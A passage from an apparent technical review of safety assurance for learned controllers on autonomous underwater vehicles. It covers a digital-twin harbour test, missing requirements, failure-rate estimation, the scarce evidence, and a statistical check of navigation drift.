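*Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Mari, Nawaf and Drap, 2025) tested a learned controller on a real BlueROV2 in Marseille harbour. The obstacles existed only in a computer model of the site, so hitting one could not damage the robot. Acoustic positioning and a cable to the surface removed two other common difficulties. The controller uses the robot's distance to the edges of the permitted area only as an input when choosing a heading. A safety envelope would need a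 separate check that could overrule that choice. *CORL-AUV* also tested a learned controller outside the tank, at a real underwater site.

### Requirements and evidence

Rules for autonomous surface ships do not carry over to submerged vehicles, because a ship can use satellite positioning and radio throughout its voyage and its monitor does not need to check for ice overhead. A useful requirement for a submerged vehicle would have to state how much drift the operator must assume, how long the vehicle may go without a position fix, and what it does where it cannot surface. In 2022, Dong, Huang and colleagues observed in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that learning-enabled systems in general lacked validated standards and policies.

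One proposed method estimates a network's failure rate by combining how often each kind of input occurs in service with how robust the network is to small changes around it. The input frequencies are hard to establish for a vehicle that has spent little time at sea. The method's case studies reflect this problem, since the underwater vehicle was simulated and the physical test used a ground vehicle. Cost is partly responsible, and *Modeling and Safety Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Behaviors* describes testing in operational conditions as extremely expensive.

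There is much less evidence for underwater vehicles than for aircraft, and less than for cars. Auto GCAS has saved pilots in service, and a car with a safety stack is already on sale. The underwater results here consist of 60 simulated fault missions, a proof for four starting points and one rudder failure near the surface of a lake.

Operators could collect some of the missing evidence fairly easily on ordinary missions, before anyone trusts a learned controller near the fence. Whenever a vehicle surfaces and gets a satellite fix, they can compare the fix with the estimated position to check whether the drift stayed within the allowance. If it did so on all of 300 independent dives under similar conditions, they could be 95% confident that drift exceeds the allowance on fewer than about 1% of such dives.
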